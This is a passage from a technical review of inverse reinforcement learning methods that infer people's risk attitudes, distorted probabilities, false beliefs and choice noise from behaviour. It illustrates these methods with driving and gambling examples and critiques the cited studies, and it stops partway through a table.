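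One of the inferred envelopes is also hard to interpret as fear. It gave braking by the car ahead a very low probability but allowed a wide range of probabilities for acceleration. Singh and colleagues use this to explain why the participant often braked early, yet a car that accelerates away doesn't endanger the car behind. The envelope improved the predictions by about 13%, but it may have captured this driver's habit more than an attitude toward risk.

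Singh and colleagues also argue that changing the cost weights cannot replace the risk measure, because the six-lengths participant's weights were "extremely similar" under both models. Three of the four weights they report were that similar, but the weight on coming closer than 2.5 metres, where the cars almost touch, was 0.092 in the risk-sensitive model and 0.047 in the risk-neutral one. The two models therefore also gave different estimates of how much this person minded a near-collision.

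### Choosing the situations

An observer learns nothing new when a driver leaves a gap of 3 metres for the tenth time. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a method intended to avoid such redundant demonstrations. People near a robot often have to respond to it, so the robot can choose which situations they face. Each response cuts the envelope from some direction. For each manoeuvre open to the robot, the learner simulates possible responses, works out the directions of the resulting cuts, and favours manoeuvres whose cuts would come from new directions.

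On six simulated demonstrators, with 30 training runs each, the active version reached accurate predictions sooner than the original and varied less between runs. The test with people, in a driving simulator, was much weaker. Participants followed a car that chose a manoeuvre every four seconds. Because they tended to change their style between drives to do better, Chen and colleagues did not compare the two versions directly. They examined a single continuous drive and checked whether the active version would have favoured the manoeuvres that turned out to be informative.

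The main boundary of the envelope came from one moment in that drive, when the participant kept up a high speed for about four seconds while the gap was closing fast. Chen and colleagues conclude that this person thought the car ahead was unlikely to brake, and call the participant risk-seeking. But they also report that people in the simulator usually could not act fully as they intended because the controls were unfamiliar. Four seconds of distraction or a misjudged pedal would have produced the same boundary. Active querying makes this problem worse, because a learner that keeps moving on to untried directions collects few repeated choices that might expose a slip.

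The method also assumes that the envelope stays fixed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adjust their view of the odds as they watch what happens, and people have a reason to do so when a learner changes how often it brakes.

### Bending the outcomes instead

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) models risk preferences by transforming outcomes rather than probabilities. It assumes that the demonstrator adds up all the reward from a task, converts the total into value with an increasing utility function U, and acts to maximise the average of U(total reward). The demonstrator is risk-neutral if U is a straight line, risk-averse if U flattens as it rises, because further gains add less and less value, and risk-seeking if U steepens.

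In this model, people's choices depend on what they have already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the sure money if their wallet is empty but gamble if it already holds €1,000. A single utility curve U can explain both choices. Suppose U is the square root and the gamble pays out with probability 0.4. With an empty wallet, the sure option is worth √50 = 7.07 and the gamble 0.4 × √150 = 4.90. With €1,000 in hand, the sure option is worth √1,050 = 32.40 and the gamble 0.4 × √1,150 + 0.6 × √1,000 = 32.54.

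Most IRL methods assume a Markovian demonstrator, whose choices depend only on the current state and not on how the person reached it. If the state omits the money in the wallet, these methods must treat one of these choices as noise. A coherent risk measure cannot explain the switch either. It is translation invariant, so adding €1,000 to every outcome shifts both options' scores by the same amount and leaves the preference unchanged.

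Singh and colleagues object in turn to utility curves. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that a curve with even slight risk aversion over moderate stakes implies an absurd amount of it over large ones. A coherent risk measure avoids this because its score grows in proportion to the stakes. Which restriction matters more probably depends on the task. Rabin's result is a serious worry in driving, where the same decision can lead to a small delay or a fatal crash.

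Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer knows the reward function. They describe learning the reward and the curve together as the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, and leave it for later work. The assumption is reasonable in a game played for money. For the late driver, it means the observer knows in advance that a crash is as bad as losing 2,000 minutes, which is one of the main things an observer of real driving would want to find out.

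For this driver, we can set U to 0 for a crash, which loses 2,000 minutes, and to 1 for saving 10 minutes. Speeding then has an average utility of 0.99. A straight-line utility curve gives the normal trip 0.995, so a risk-neutral driver keeps to the limit. A driver who speeds must give the normal trip 0.99 or less, which is below the straight line, so the observer concludes that this driver likes to gamble. Under a coherent risk measure, the observer interpreted the same choice as optimism. Neither method can reveal that someone else would bear the loss from a crash, because both take the driver's losses as given.

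### Why one environment is not enough

Even when the reward is known and the driver makes no mistakes, many utility curves can explain a single choice. Lazzati and Metelli define the feasible set as all the utility functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. For the late driver, this set includes every rising curve that gives the normal trip a utility of at most 0.99. One curve might give it 0.98 and another 0.2. If rain raises the chance of a crash to 0.03, speeding has an average utility of 0.97, so the driver would slow down under the first curve and speed under the second.

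Lazzati and Metelli prove that such disagreements can arise when either the probabilities or the rewards change. A machine that copies the demonstrator can go wrong even when neither changes. Lazzati and Metelli construct a case in which a policy is almost perfect according to one feasible curve and far from optimal according to another.

Watching the person in several environments helps to determine the utility curve. If the observer could vary the chance of a crash and saw the driver stop speeding when it reached 0.02, that would fix the utility of a normal trip at 0.98. Varying the time saved or the severity of the crash would fix other points on the curve. Lazzati and Metelli prove that optimal behaviour in every possible environment determines the curve uniquely if the environments have at least three states, two actions and two steps.

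This inference depends on the demonstrator knowing the odds. A risk-neutral driver who believes crashes are ten times rarer than they are would keep speeding until the true chance of a crash reached about 0.05. The observer would then put the utility of a normal trip at 0.95 and infer a marked taste for gambling.

### Two algorithms and fifteen volunteers

Because data are finite and people don't act perfectly optimally, Lazzati and Metelli accept curves that fit the demonstrator's behavior only approximately. For any curve, they calculate how much average utility the demonstrator lost in each environment by not acting optimally for that curve, then add up the losses. The curve counts as compatible if the total is no more than a chosen tolerance, Δ. Their first algorithm, CATY-UL, performs this check on any curve a researcher proposes.

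The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a compatible utility curve. It starts with a guess, finds the best policy for it, and compares the totals this policy would earn with those the demonstrator earned. It lowers the curve at totals the policy reaches more often than the demonstrator and raises it at totals the demonstrator reaches more often. It then adjusts the curve so that it still rises and is nowhere too steep, and repeats the process. Both algorithms round the running total, because the number of exact totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

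The slack means a small error need not rule out the true curve. But because Δ is a total, it does not distinguish one disastrous mistake from many slightly poor choices, and TRACTOR-UL looks for the curve that minimizes the loss from the demonstrator's mistakes. If somebody often gambles by accident, a curve that makes gambling attractive will tend to fit better than the true one.

In the experiment, 15 members of the researchers' laboratory considered an imaginary money game with five steps and four levels. At each step a player could stay put and collect the level's normal pay, collect double with a one-in-five risk of dropping a level, or collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. The bottom level paid nothing. Staying put throughout would earn €150. The participants knew all the rules and said what they would do in 33 situations that differed in level, step and money earned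 so far.

Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on the money earned. Lazzati and Metelli take this as support for their model, and it is evidence against the idea that people consider only the current state. But random answers would also have varied with the money earned, so we can't tell from this count alone whether the participants had nonlinear utility curves or were answering inconsistently.

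They then tested four curves on each participant. One came from direct questioning with the standard gamble, in which people state what chance of winning €5,000 they would value as much as a smaller, certain sum. For each curve, the table shows how much utility participants would have lost through their choices if that curve were their true one, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Utility curve | Attitude | Average loss | Range |
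|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | Risk-averse | 13% | 1–30% |
| The person's own standard-gamble answers | Varies | 22% | 0–76% |
| Straight line | Risk-neutral | 28% | 1–62% |
| Square | Risk-seeking | 45% | 1–91% |

The square root fitted better than the straight line on average, so the group behaved as if somewhat risk-averse. More surprisingly, it also fitted 12 of the 15 people better than the curve inferred from their own answers. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot apply their attitude to single gambles to a series of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. If the first explanation is right, some of what looks like risk attitude in the game is difficulty planning ahead.

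For three participants, every curve left a loss of at least 28%. A more sharply bent curve might suit them, or they may have chosen badly by their own standards, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. All four curves fitted two other participants to within about 1%, so their choices revealed almost nothing about their attitude to risk. The same ambiguity appeared with another participant, for whom TRACTOR-UL ended at different curves when the researchers started it from different ones.

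### Copying the results without explaining them

A machine could also reproduce a demonstrator's risk-taking without inferring a risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, train it to earn the same distribution of total rewards as the demonstrator. Earlier work matched the mean and the CVaR at a single level, but different distributions can share both values. For example, a 10% chance of losing 50 and a 1% chance of losing 500 both have a mean loss of 5 and a CVaR of 50 at level 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli instead match the whole distribution using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between those two gambles is 9.

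The machine can provably match the demonstrator exactly if its actions depend on the current state, the step and the running total of reward. Without the running total, the distance can be at least 0.5 even in a task of three steps that each give a reward of at most 1. The simpler of the two algorithms, RS-BC, rounds the running total, counts how often the demonstrator took each action for each combination of state, step and rounded total, and copies those frequencies. The other, RS-KT, also uses knowledge of how the environment works and needs fewer demonstrations. The main results again assume a known reward.

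This approach makes no claim about preferences, so it doesn't mistake a slip for a preference, but it does copy the slip. If a driver crashes on 1% of trips through tiredness, a perfect imitator will also crash on 1% of trips. Matching may also be imprecise for rare disasters. If the Wasserstein distance is ε, the imitator's average is guaranteed to be within ε of the demonstrator's, but its CVaR at level α only within ε/α, which is a hundred times looser for the worst 1% of cases.

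In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) infer rewards, but treat the reward for an action as random. Standard IRL looks for rewards under which the demonstrator does at least as well as the learner on average. They instead look for first-order stochastic dominance, which means the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given total reward. Their method penalises rewards in proportion to how far they violate this condition, which lets it learn the spread of the rewards as well as their average.

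In one test, a simulated risk-averse agent on a grid could head for either of two valuable squares, one of which paid an unpredictable amount. The agent chose the more reliable square in nine of ten demonstrations. The method found both squares and identified which was unpredictable, whereas a Bayesian method that matches averages did not. The method could do this because Wu and colleagues had trained its policy to be risk-averse. In their main experiments, they fix the risk measure beforehand, usually as CVaR at level 0.05, and leave learning it from demonstrations to future work.

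The method assumes the demonstrator's attitude to risk and infers how risky the world is, while Singh and colleagues infer the attitude from the behaviour. Wu and colleagues report that the method still works when the assumed risk measure is somewhat wrong, but not when it is too far from the demonstrator's own. If the agent had been careless and often wandered to the unpredictable square, a method that assumes caution could infer that the square's reward was steady or very large. A machine trained on that conclusion would go there too.

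## Misjudged danger: distorted probabilities and false beliefs

Someone who takes a bad risk may know the odds but weight them oddly, or may be wrong about the odds. Researchers have built planners that model each case. Some distort probabilities, mostly using ideas from behavioural economics, and others act on false beliefs.

### Prospect theory's two curves

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) starts with a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble pays $104 on average, but people tend to take the certain $100. To predict such choices, the paper uses cumulative prospect theory (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), which transforms both the outcomes and the probabilities nonlinearly.

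People in this theory judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now. A gain or loss x has the value

v(x) = x^α for gains and v(x) = −λ(−x)^η for losses.

When α and η are below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. When λ is above 1, a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. A probability p receives the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

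with a different constant, δ, in place of γ for losses. Tung and colleagues list Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates as α = η = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. These give the following weights:

| True probability | 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a gain | 5.5% | 26% | 42% | 61% | 91% |
| Weight for a loss | 4.0% | 26% | 45% | 67% | 95% |

People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. In Kwon and colleagues' example, a person chooses between $100 for certain and a 0.8 probability of $130. The person values $130 at 1.26 times as much as $100, but gives the 0.8 probability a weight of 0.61. The gamble is therefore worth about 0.61 × 1.26 = 0.77 times as much to them as the sure $100, so they refuse it. They value the gamble the same as about $74 for certain.

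The refusal here comes almost entirely from the probability weighting. With the true probability, the gamble would be worth 0.8 × 1.26 = 1.01 times the sure sum, and the person would barely accept it. But a more sharply bent value curve could produce the same refusal without any weighting. With a square-root curve, for instance, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1.14 = 0.91 times the sure sum. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the weighting or the value curve caused it.

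Gambles with several prizes need an extra rule. Suppose a lottery has ten equally likely prizes, from $90 to $99. If each probability of 0.1 were weighted separately, it would get a weight of 0.19. The ten weights would add up to 1.9, and the lottery would look much better than a sure $100. The cumulative version of the theory avoids this by ranking the outcomes. The best gain gets the weight w(p₁), the next best gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) explains that this ranking preserves first-order stochastic dominance, so a gamble that is never better than another is no longer valued above it.

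The standard curves make the late driver more careful, because a 1% chance of crashing counts as 4% and the loss itself counts more than double. Such a driver would speed only if a crash seemed less bad than losing about 140 minutes, compared with 990 minutes for a risk-neutral driver. If the driver actually speeds because of a false belief that crashes are rare, an observer who assumes the standard curves will be further from the true figure of 2,000 than one who assumes no distortion. Modeling the average person's bias can therefore make the inference worse for someone who errs in the opposite direction.

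### A yellow light and a tower of cups

Kwon and colleagues first surveyed 30 people online, asking them to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, it would cost them $500, while stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red 95% of the time in some versions, which made stopping better on average, and 5% of the time in others, which made accelerating better. The researchers also varied the time limit and how they presented the odds. Some questions gave no odds, some gave the percentage, and some gave a count, such as 19 red lights for the last 380 cars that had accelerated.

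Most people stopped in every version, even when accelerating had the higher expected reward. The Boltzmann formula can't reproduce this, because it never gives the worse option more than an even chance. The prospect theory model could reproduce it by inflating the 5% chance and the loss. It fitted much better than the Boltzmann model when the light rarely turned red, and about equally well when the light usually turned red. In separate questions where one option was much better, people chose it 93% of the time, so they weren't answering carelessly.

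Distorted probabilities are only one explanation for why people stop. People may also dislike running a red light because it is dangerous or illegal, regardless of the fine. A model that includes only the two fines will represent this reluctance as a distorted probability or an exaggerated loss.

The other task was to stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Of the 50 people who answered online, a large majority preferred the stable tower. Tversky and Kahneman's parameters predict the opposite. They inflate the 20% chance of success to 26% and value 105 points 4.30 times as much as 20, which makes the unstable tower worth 0.26 × 4.30 = 1.12 times the stable one. Kwon and colleagues instead fitted the parameters to the choices, then measured how well the model reproduced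 those same choices. The close fit shows that the model is flexible enough to describe people who avoid long shots, but it is poor evidence for the usual weighting curve.

Ten people then built towers with the real robot and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the Boltzmann model, it predicted the unstable tower and often reached for a cup the person wanted. When it used the prospect theory model, it got in the way less and people finished sooner. Better prediction helped, although a robot that always predicted the popular choice might have done as well.

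Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their robot must know the rewards and probabilities in advance, and that the extra parameters could overfit when data are scarce. Both studies with people also involved single decisions, while driving and surgery involve long series of decisions.

### Fitting the curves to longer tasks

In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) fit a value curve to a series of decisions. They model the decision-maker as a person who learns by trial and error. After each step, this person compares what happened with what they expected, and the curve magnifies or shrinks the difference before the person updates their estimates. A strongly loss-averse person therefore learns more from a disappointment than from an equally large pleasant surprise.

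The method takes the rewards as given and looks for the curve:

1. It guesses how steep the curve is for gains and for losses, and how sharply each side bends.
2. It works out the value that a person with this curve would eventually assign to each action, and turns those values into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann formula.
3. It calculates how probable the recorded choices are, and how a small change in each parameter would alter that probability.
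4. It moves the parameters in the direction that makes the record more probable, and repeats.

The third step is the difficult one, because no formula gives the eventual values directly. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that these values' rates of change satisfy a separate equation, which a computer can solve by repeated substitution. The usual prospect theory curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, which disrupts the calculation, so they also propose a slightly smoothed version. The search can end at a poor answer, so they run it from five random starting points and keep the best result.

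In one test, simulated agents with various curves crossed a grid with rewards and penalties. From 1,000 recorded journeys per agent, the method estimated choice probabilities to within about 5 percentage points of the true ones on average. Another test used real prices and travel times from Washington, D.C., but the passengers deciding whether to wait for a cheaper ride were simulated.

These tests measure whether the fitted curve predicts behaviour correctly, which even a wrong curve can do. The researchers generated 10,000 journeys from an agent that avoided risk when facing gains and sought it when facing losses. They then fitted an exponential curve, which must bend the same way everywhere. Its average error was 5.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the correct type of curve, but it still predicted the agent's most likely route. The method also handles probability weighting only for gambles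 with two possible outcomes, so it leaves out much of what distinguishes a distorted probability from a bent value curve.

Tung and colleagues learn the rewards and the curves together from comparisons between a robot's possible actions. Their simulated robot moves among pedestrians, and each action has 50 possible outcomes. Five features describe an outcome: how close the robot comes to people, how far they have to step aside, the robot's progress, the smoothness of its path and any collisions. A simulated teacher says which of two actions is better. One teacher judges actions by their average reward, which economists call expected utility. Two others follow prospect theory, one with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and one with stronger distortions.

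When the teacher used expected utility, the learner that assumed expected utility had lower regret than the learner that assumed prospect theory, because the latter had unnecessary parameters to estimate. With both prospect theory teachers, the learner that assumed prospect theory did better. Its regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the other learner's stayed higher because more data could not make up for its wrong model of the teacher.

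Each learner did better than the other when its assumptions matched how the researchers had generated the answers. The experiment had no human subjects, so it doesn't show which learner would do better with people, whose choices may fit neither model. It also measured regret against the teacher's own choice, so a robot that learned the teacher's values perfectly but acted on the true odds could score badly. That scoring makes sense only if the robot should respect the teacher's weighting of the odds.

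### Should a robot copy the weighting?

Kwon and colleagues call the probability weighting a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic error in judgment. Singh and colleagues use risk envelopes, which also inflate the odds of bad outcomes, but they treat this very similar distortion as part of a person's attitude to risk.

A person who refuses the $130 gamble may know that it pays $4 more on average, but be willing to give up that $4 to avoid a 20% chance of getting nothing. In that case, they have no false belief to correct. If they still refuse after hearing the arithmetic, a robot that gambles on their behalf is imposing its designers' attitude to risk.

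The case for correcting the weighting is that it can depend on how the choice is worded. Suppose the person first receives $130 and must then either return $30 or accept a 20% chance of losing it all. The possible results are the same as before, $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130. But the person now sees the options as losses, and with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters the gamble is 0.93 times as bad as the sure loss, so they take it. The same 20% chance of ending with nothing counts as 39% under the earlier wording and 26% under this one. A robot cannot act on both choices, and the person would probably be embarrassed to learn that they had contradicted themselves.

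The case for correction is also stronger when the choice is repeated. Over 1,000 such choices, always gambling has about a 99% chance of earning more than always taking the sure $100. A machine that makes the same small decision every day for thousands of people has little reason to copy the caution each person feels about a single gamble.

A robot arm that only predicts which cup someone will reach for doesn't need to judge whether the choice is wise. If a machine chooses on people's behalf, a sensible test of a choice is whether they would still make it after seeing it described in other ways. Copying people's distorted weighting of probabilities is not a safe default, because it makes the machine more careful about a 1% chance of disaster but less careful about an 80% chance, which it would treat as 67%.

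### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

False beliefs raise less of a dilemma, because people generally want to know the real odds, but these beliefs are hard to detect. A driver may think a car will stop sooner than it does, and a surgeon may believe a safety check is complete when it isn't. In both cases the action makes sense given the belief.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) learn a person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, then use those beliefs to infer the rewards in other tasks. Suppose the late driver also plays a realistic driving game in which the observer has set the value of time and the penalty for crashing. If the driver stops speeding only when the penalty reaches 9,990 minutes, they must believe the chance of a crash is about 0.001. The observer can then use that figure to interpret the driver's behaviour on real roads,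 if the driver holds the same belief there.

The method estimates the person's internal model, which is what they think each action will do. It assumes that the person chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, using values that follow from the known rewards and this internal model. Each task has its own values, but all tasks share the internal model. The algorithm adjusts the values and the model to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty when the two are inconsistent.

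Many internal models can explain a person's behavior on a single task. If a player is trying to reach a flag, for example, their actions are consistent with believing that every button leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, because that belief can't explain journeys to different flags. They also try a prior assumption that the person expects only results that some available action could really produce. This helped when the person's beliefs were wrong in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the errors varied from place to place.

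In a simulated grid, a person who had confused the direction buttons made 1,000 journeys to each training target. Standard IRL failed to recover the rewards from such misguided behaviour, but IRL with the learned beliefs succeeded. Estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Shah and colleagues' network for learning biases likewise needed either known rewards or a near-optimal demonstrator.

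Reddy and colleagues then recorded 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. Each of the game's nine landing sites served as a separate task. The players crashed often, and their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game with weaker forces. The researchers built an assistant that inferred where a player expected an action to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With its help, people landed much more often and crashed much less.

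The assistant's success shows that the inferred model was useful, but not that the players believed the game was slow. Someone who understands the physics but reacts late would also play better in a slower game. The difference matters for a dangerous driver because information can correct a false belief but won't speed up reactions. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know how something works but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. The experiment with people didn't test whether the method recovers their rewards.

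### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Observers of ordinary driving rarely have tasks with known rewards. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the rewards and the internal model at the same time, using a prior assumption about how accurate the person's beliefs are. They look for the pair that maximises

average log-probability of the actions + λ × average log-probability of what really happened next, according to the internal model.

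Here λ represents how confident the observer is that the person's beliefs are accurate, not loss aversion. A large λ forces the internal model to match reality. If λ is small, the model can differ from reality, and the method cannot tell whether someone values an outcome highly or is too optimistic about reaching it.

Wei and colleagues tested three values of λ on an expert crossing a grid of 25 squares to one corner. With λ at 0.5 or 10, the method placed high rewards only near the correct corner. At 0.001, it spread them to squares much further away, and the internal model allowed diagonal moves towards the goal, which the rules forbid. The result favours a large λ, but the demonstrator in this test really was an expert. For the late driver with the false belief, a large λ would make the method infer the same small penalty for crashing as standard IRL. With a small λ, a large penalty combined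 with optimistic odds could also explain the driving, and the data might not be enough to tell which explanation is right. They leave the choice of a suitable prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

Evans and colleagues instead list in advance the ways a person might go wrong. Their model of a person includes preferences, beliefs, a level of noise and a tendency to overvalue the near future. They represent this tendency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Someone who discounts this way can prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A naive person fails to foresee such changes of mind, while a sophisticated one plans around them.

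The observer first treats every value within a set range as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of values best explain the recorded actions. In one example, a person sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Under the model, this means the person either chooses very noisily or is naive and gave in to temptation. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the doughnuts, since they set out for it, but only slightly more. A driver who plans to keep to the speed limit and then speeds on seeing an empty road could be making a similar mistake.

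Another example shows someone taking an indirect route to the café. They may have been avoiding the doughnut shop, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of these two journeys, without telling them what the traveller knew. For each journey, the model's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched people's, and both rankings put false beliefs and simple preferences above the tendency to give in to temptation or plan around it.

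The comparison on preferences was less decisive. The model and 50 human judges were given three journeys, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, and 54% of the judges chose the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues describe the human result as a majority, but its margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is quite possible. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the model's assumptions about people match theirs. Judges who are wrong about a danger may misread a driver in the same way as the model.

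### Choosing between clips

Another approach asks people to compare short recordings of behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, aim to separate a person's goals from their beliefs even when the beliefs are wrong. They assume that the person scores each clip by

the sum of the rewards in the clip + V(final state),

where V is the person's own estimate of how well things will go afterwards. Suppose a viewer wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and wrongly believes that it can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. The viewer may prefer a clip in which the robot moves left, away from the treasure. A learner that assumes accurate beliefs would conclude that the viewer likes the left side. With the score above, the mistake goes into V and leaves the rewards alone.

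Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two conditions. First, a reward function must describe how the person ranks complete futures, including uncertain ones. Second, when the person compares two clips, they must imagine both continuing according to one fixed picture of how the world works, and prefer the clip with the better imagined future. The picture can be false, but in it the robot's current position must not affect how the robot spends its time in the long run. If a reward function and V together reproduce all the person's choices between clips, that reward function then ranks complete futures correctly.

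One test of the method used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid. Only one of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same rewards from both, but needed roughly 15,000 choices from each to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the full range. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the two values of V then cancelled out.

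A clip of dangerous driving shows whether a crash happened, so viewers can compare a crash with a number of late arrivals without estimating any odds. However, the first condition also requires people to rank uncertain futures by their average total reward. The method can therefore reveal how much somebody minds a crash, but it assumes they have no further dislike of risk.

### When a bias helps the observer

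A bias can even make behaviour more informative, if the observer knows exactly what it is. Suppose one driver considers a crash as bad as losing 2,000 minutes, and another as bad as losing 3,000. If both know the odds and never err, neither speeds, and the observer can't tell them apart. If both choose noisily at a known β of 0.05, the first speeds on 38% of late trips and the second on 27%, so the observer can tell them apart given enough trips. In a similar example from *Human irrationality*, a driver who plans well ahead merges and stays in lane whether or not they like going fast, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side.

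The researchers simulated people with eight different biases in 20 random environments. They gave an observer the correct model of each person and measured how much probability it assigned to the person's true rewards among 64 possibilities. With enough data, the observer learned more from seven of the eight biases, at some strength, than from perfect rationality. Optimism, which inflates the probability of good outcomes and inflates it more for better ones, was the most informative. This may be because an optimist's beliefs depend on their rewards, so each action gives extra evidence of what they want.

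The exception was a simplified form of prospect theory, which distorts the size of gains and losses but leaves probabilities alone, so the result is not evidence about probability weighting. The results for the other biases depend on the observer knowing the type and strength of the bias. This is a serious condition, because an observer of real drivers would not know the type or strength of their optimism. When the observer in the simulations wrongly treated a biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

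False beliefs may also fade as people gain experience, and this learning is evidence about their preferences. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes a person choosing between two buttons, each of which delivers an apple or a banana at random. If the person knows that the buttons are equivalent, their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. But if they are still learning, they tend to repeat a choice that produced the fruit they like, which reveals their preference.

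An observer who doesn't realise that the demonstrator is still learning loses this evidence and may be misled. In a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions, the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. That figure had barely risen after 181 journeys by a learner the observer assumed was experienced. The earliest journeys were the most misleading, which supports the common approach of letting demonstrators practise before recording starts. But practice does little to correct beliefs about rare disasters. A driver who speeds on 100 late trips, each with a 1% chance of a crash, has a 37% chance of never crashing, and may then become more confident.

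## Random error, fatigue and time pressure

People who know the odds can still choose badly by accident. These errors usually distort inferences about their preferences, because random choices pull behaviour towards the middle of the available options, and most people's preferences lie to one side of it. Errors would do little harm if they scattered evenly around what the person prefers.

Economists often measure risk attitude with a list of ten rows. Each row offers a safer gamble and a riskier one, and the riskier gamble gets better from one row to the next. Someone who makes no errors chooses the safer gamble in the first few rows, then switches once. The number of safe choices measures their caution.

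If a person who would otherwise make k safe choices answers 30% of the ten rows by flipping a coin, they make 0.7 × k + 1.5 safe choices on average. Someone who would otherwise make four averages 4.3 and looks more cautious than they are, while someone who would otherwise make seven averages 6.4 and looks bolder.

Driving resembles a list of choices in which the safe option is nearly always right. If the safe action is right in all of 100 situations and a driver picks at random between the safe and risky actions in ten of them, the log will contain about five risky actions. No extra safe actions offset these, because the driver already takes the safe action in the other 90. Errors by careful people therefore tend to look like recklessness.

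### Two lists with opposite answers

Several experiments had found that people who scored lower on cognitive tests were more risk-averse. In *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues suspected that the lists caused this result. They invited a random sample of Danish adults to take part online, tested them with 20 pattern puzzles, and gave them two lists about a year apart. Every gamble had two equally likely prizes, and participants received the result of one of their choices in real money.

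On the first list, the safer gamble paid 30 or 50 kroner, and the riskier one paid 5 kroner or a larger prize that rose from 60 to 220. A risk-neutral person makes two safe choices on this list. On the second list, the safer gamble paid 25 or 45 kroner and the larger prize rose from 40 to 215, so a risk-neutral person makes five safe choices. A person with the estimated average risk aversion makes three safe choices on the first list and six on the second. If that person answers 30% of rows by coin flip, the averages become 3.6 and 5.7, so they look more cautious than they are on the first list and less cautious on the second.

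The results followed this pattern. People with higher test scores made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.07 among 1,756 people) and more on the second (+0.11 among 1,142). The reversal also appeared among the 905 people who took both lists and switched at least once on each (−0.12 and +0.08), and higher scorers cannot be both less and more risk-averse than everyone else. The effects were small, though, with a typical difference in test score (one standard deviation) corresponding to a difference of 0.1 to 0.2 safe choices.

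Andersson and colleagues then fitted a utility curve and a separate noise parameter to the choices of everyone who had completed both lists. When only risk aversion could vary with the test score, higher scorers seemed slightly less risk-averse, although the evidence was weak. When noise could vary as well, that link halved and was no longer statistically significant, while higher scorers' choices were clearly less noisy.

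Some differences in risk attitude remained when the model allowed the noise to vary. Agreeable people and people open to new experiences were more risk-averse in both versions of the model. Age had no clear link with risk aversion until the noise could vary, because older people's choices were noisier, which had hidden that they were slightly less risk-averse.

Instead of choosing at random, some people may like to switch near the middle of a list, and Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that this habit also fits earlier experiments. It would produce the same two correlations if people with lower scores relied on it more. Either way, a learner that treats the number of safe choices as a preference will be wrong, but it can reduce the error by combining lists biased toward safe choices with lists biased toward risky ones. Beyond these lists, the meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision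 errors but not risk preferences* (2022) warns that most risk-taking tasks are built so that random choices count as risk-seeking.

### When greater caution looks like less

Adding noise to a model does not guarantee that it will rank people correctly. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, give the example of choosing between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use the utility curve

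U(x) = x^(1 − ω) / (1 − ω),

where ω is the person's risk aversion. At ω = 0 the curve is a straight line, and anybody with ω above 0.19 prefers the sure $5. The standard model calculates the average utility of each option and puts it through the same formula that defines a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. With β = 1, the formula gives:

| Risk aversion, ω | 0 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
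| Chance of taking the gamble | 87% | 33% | 22% | 33% | 44% |

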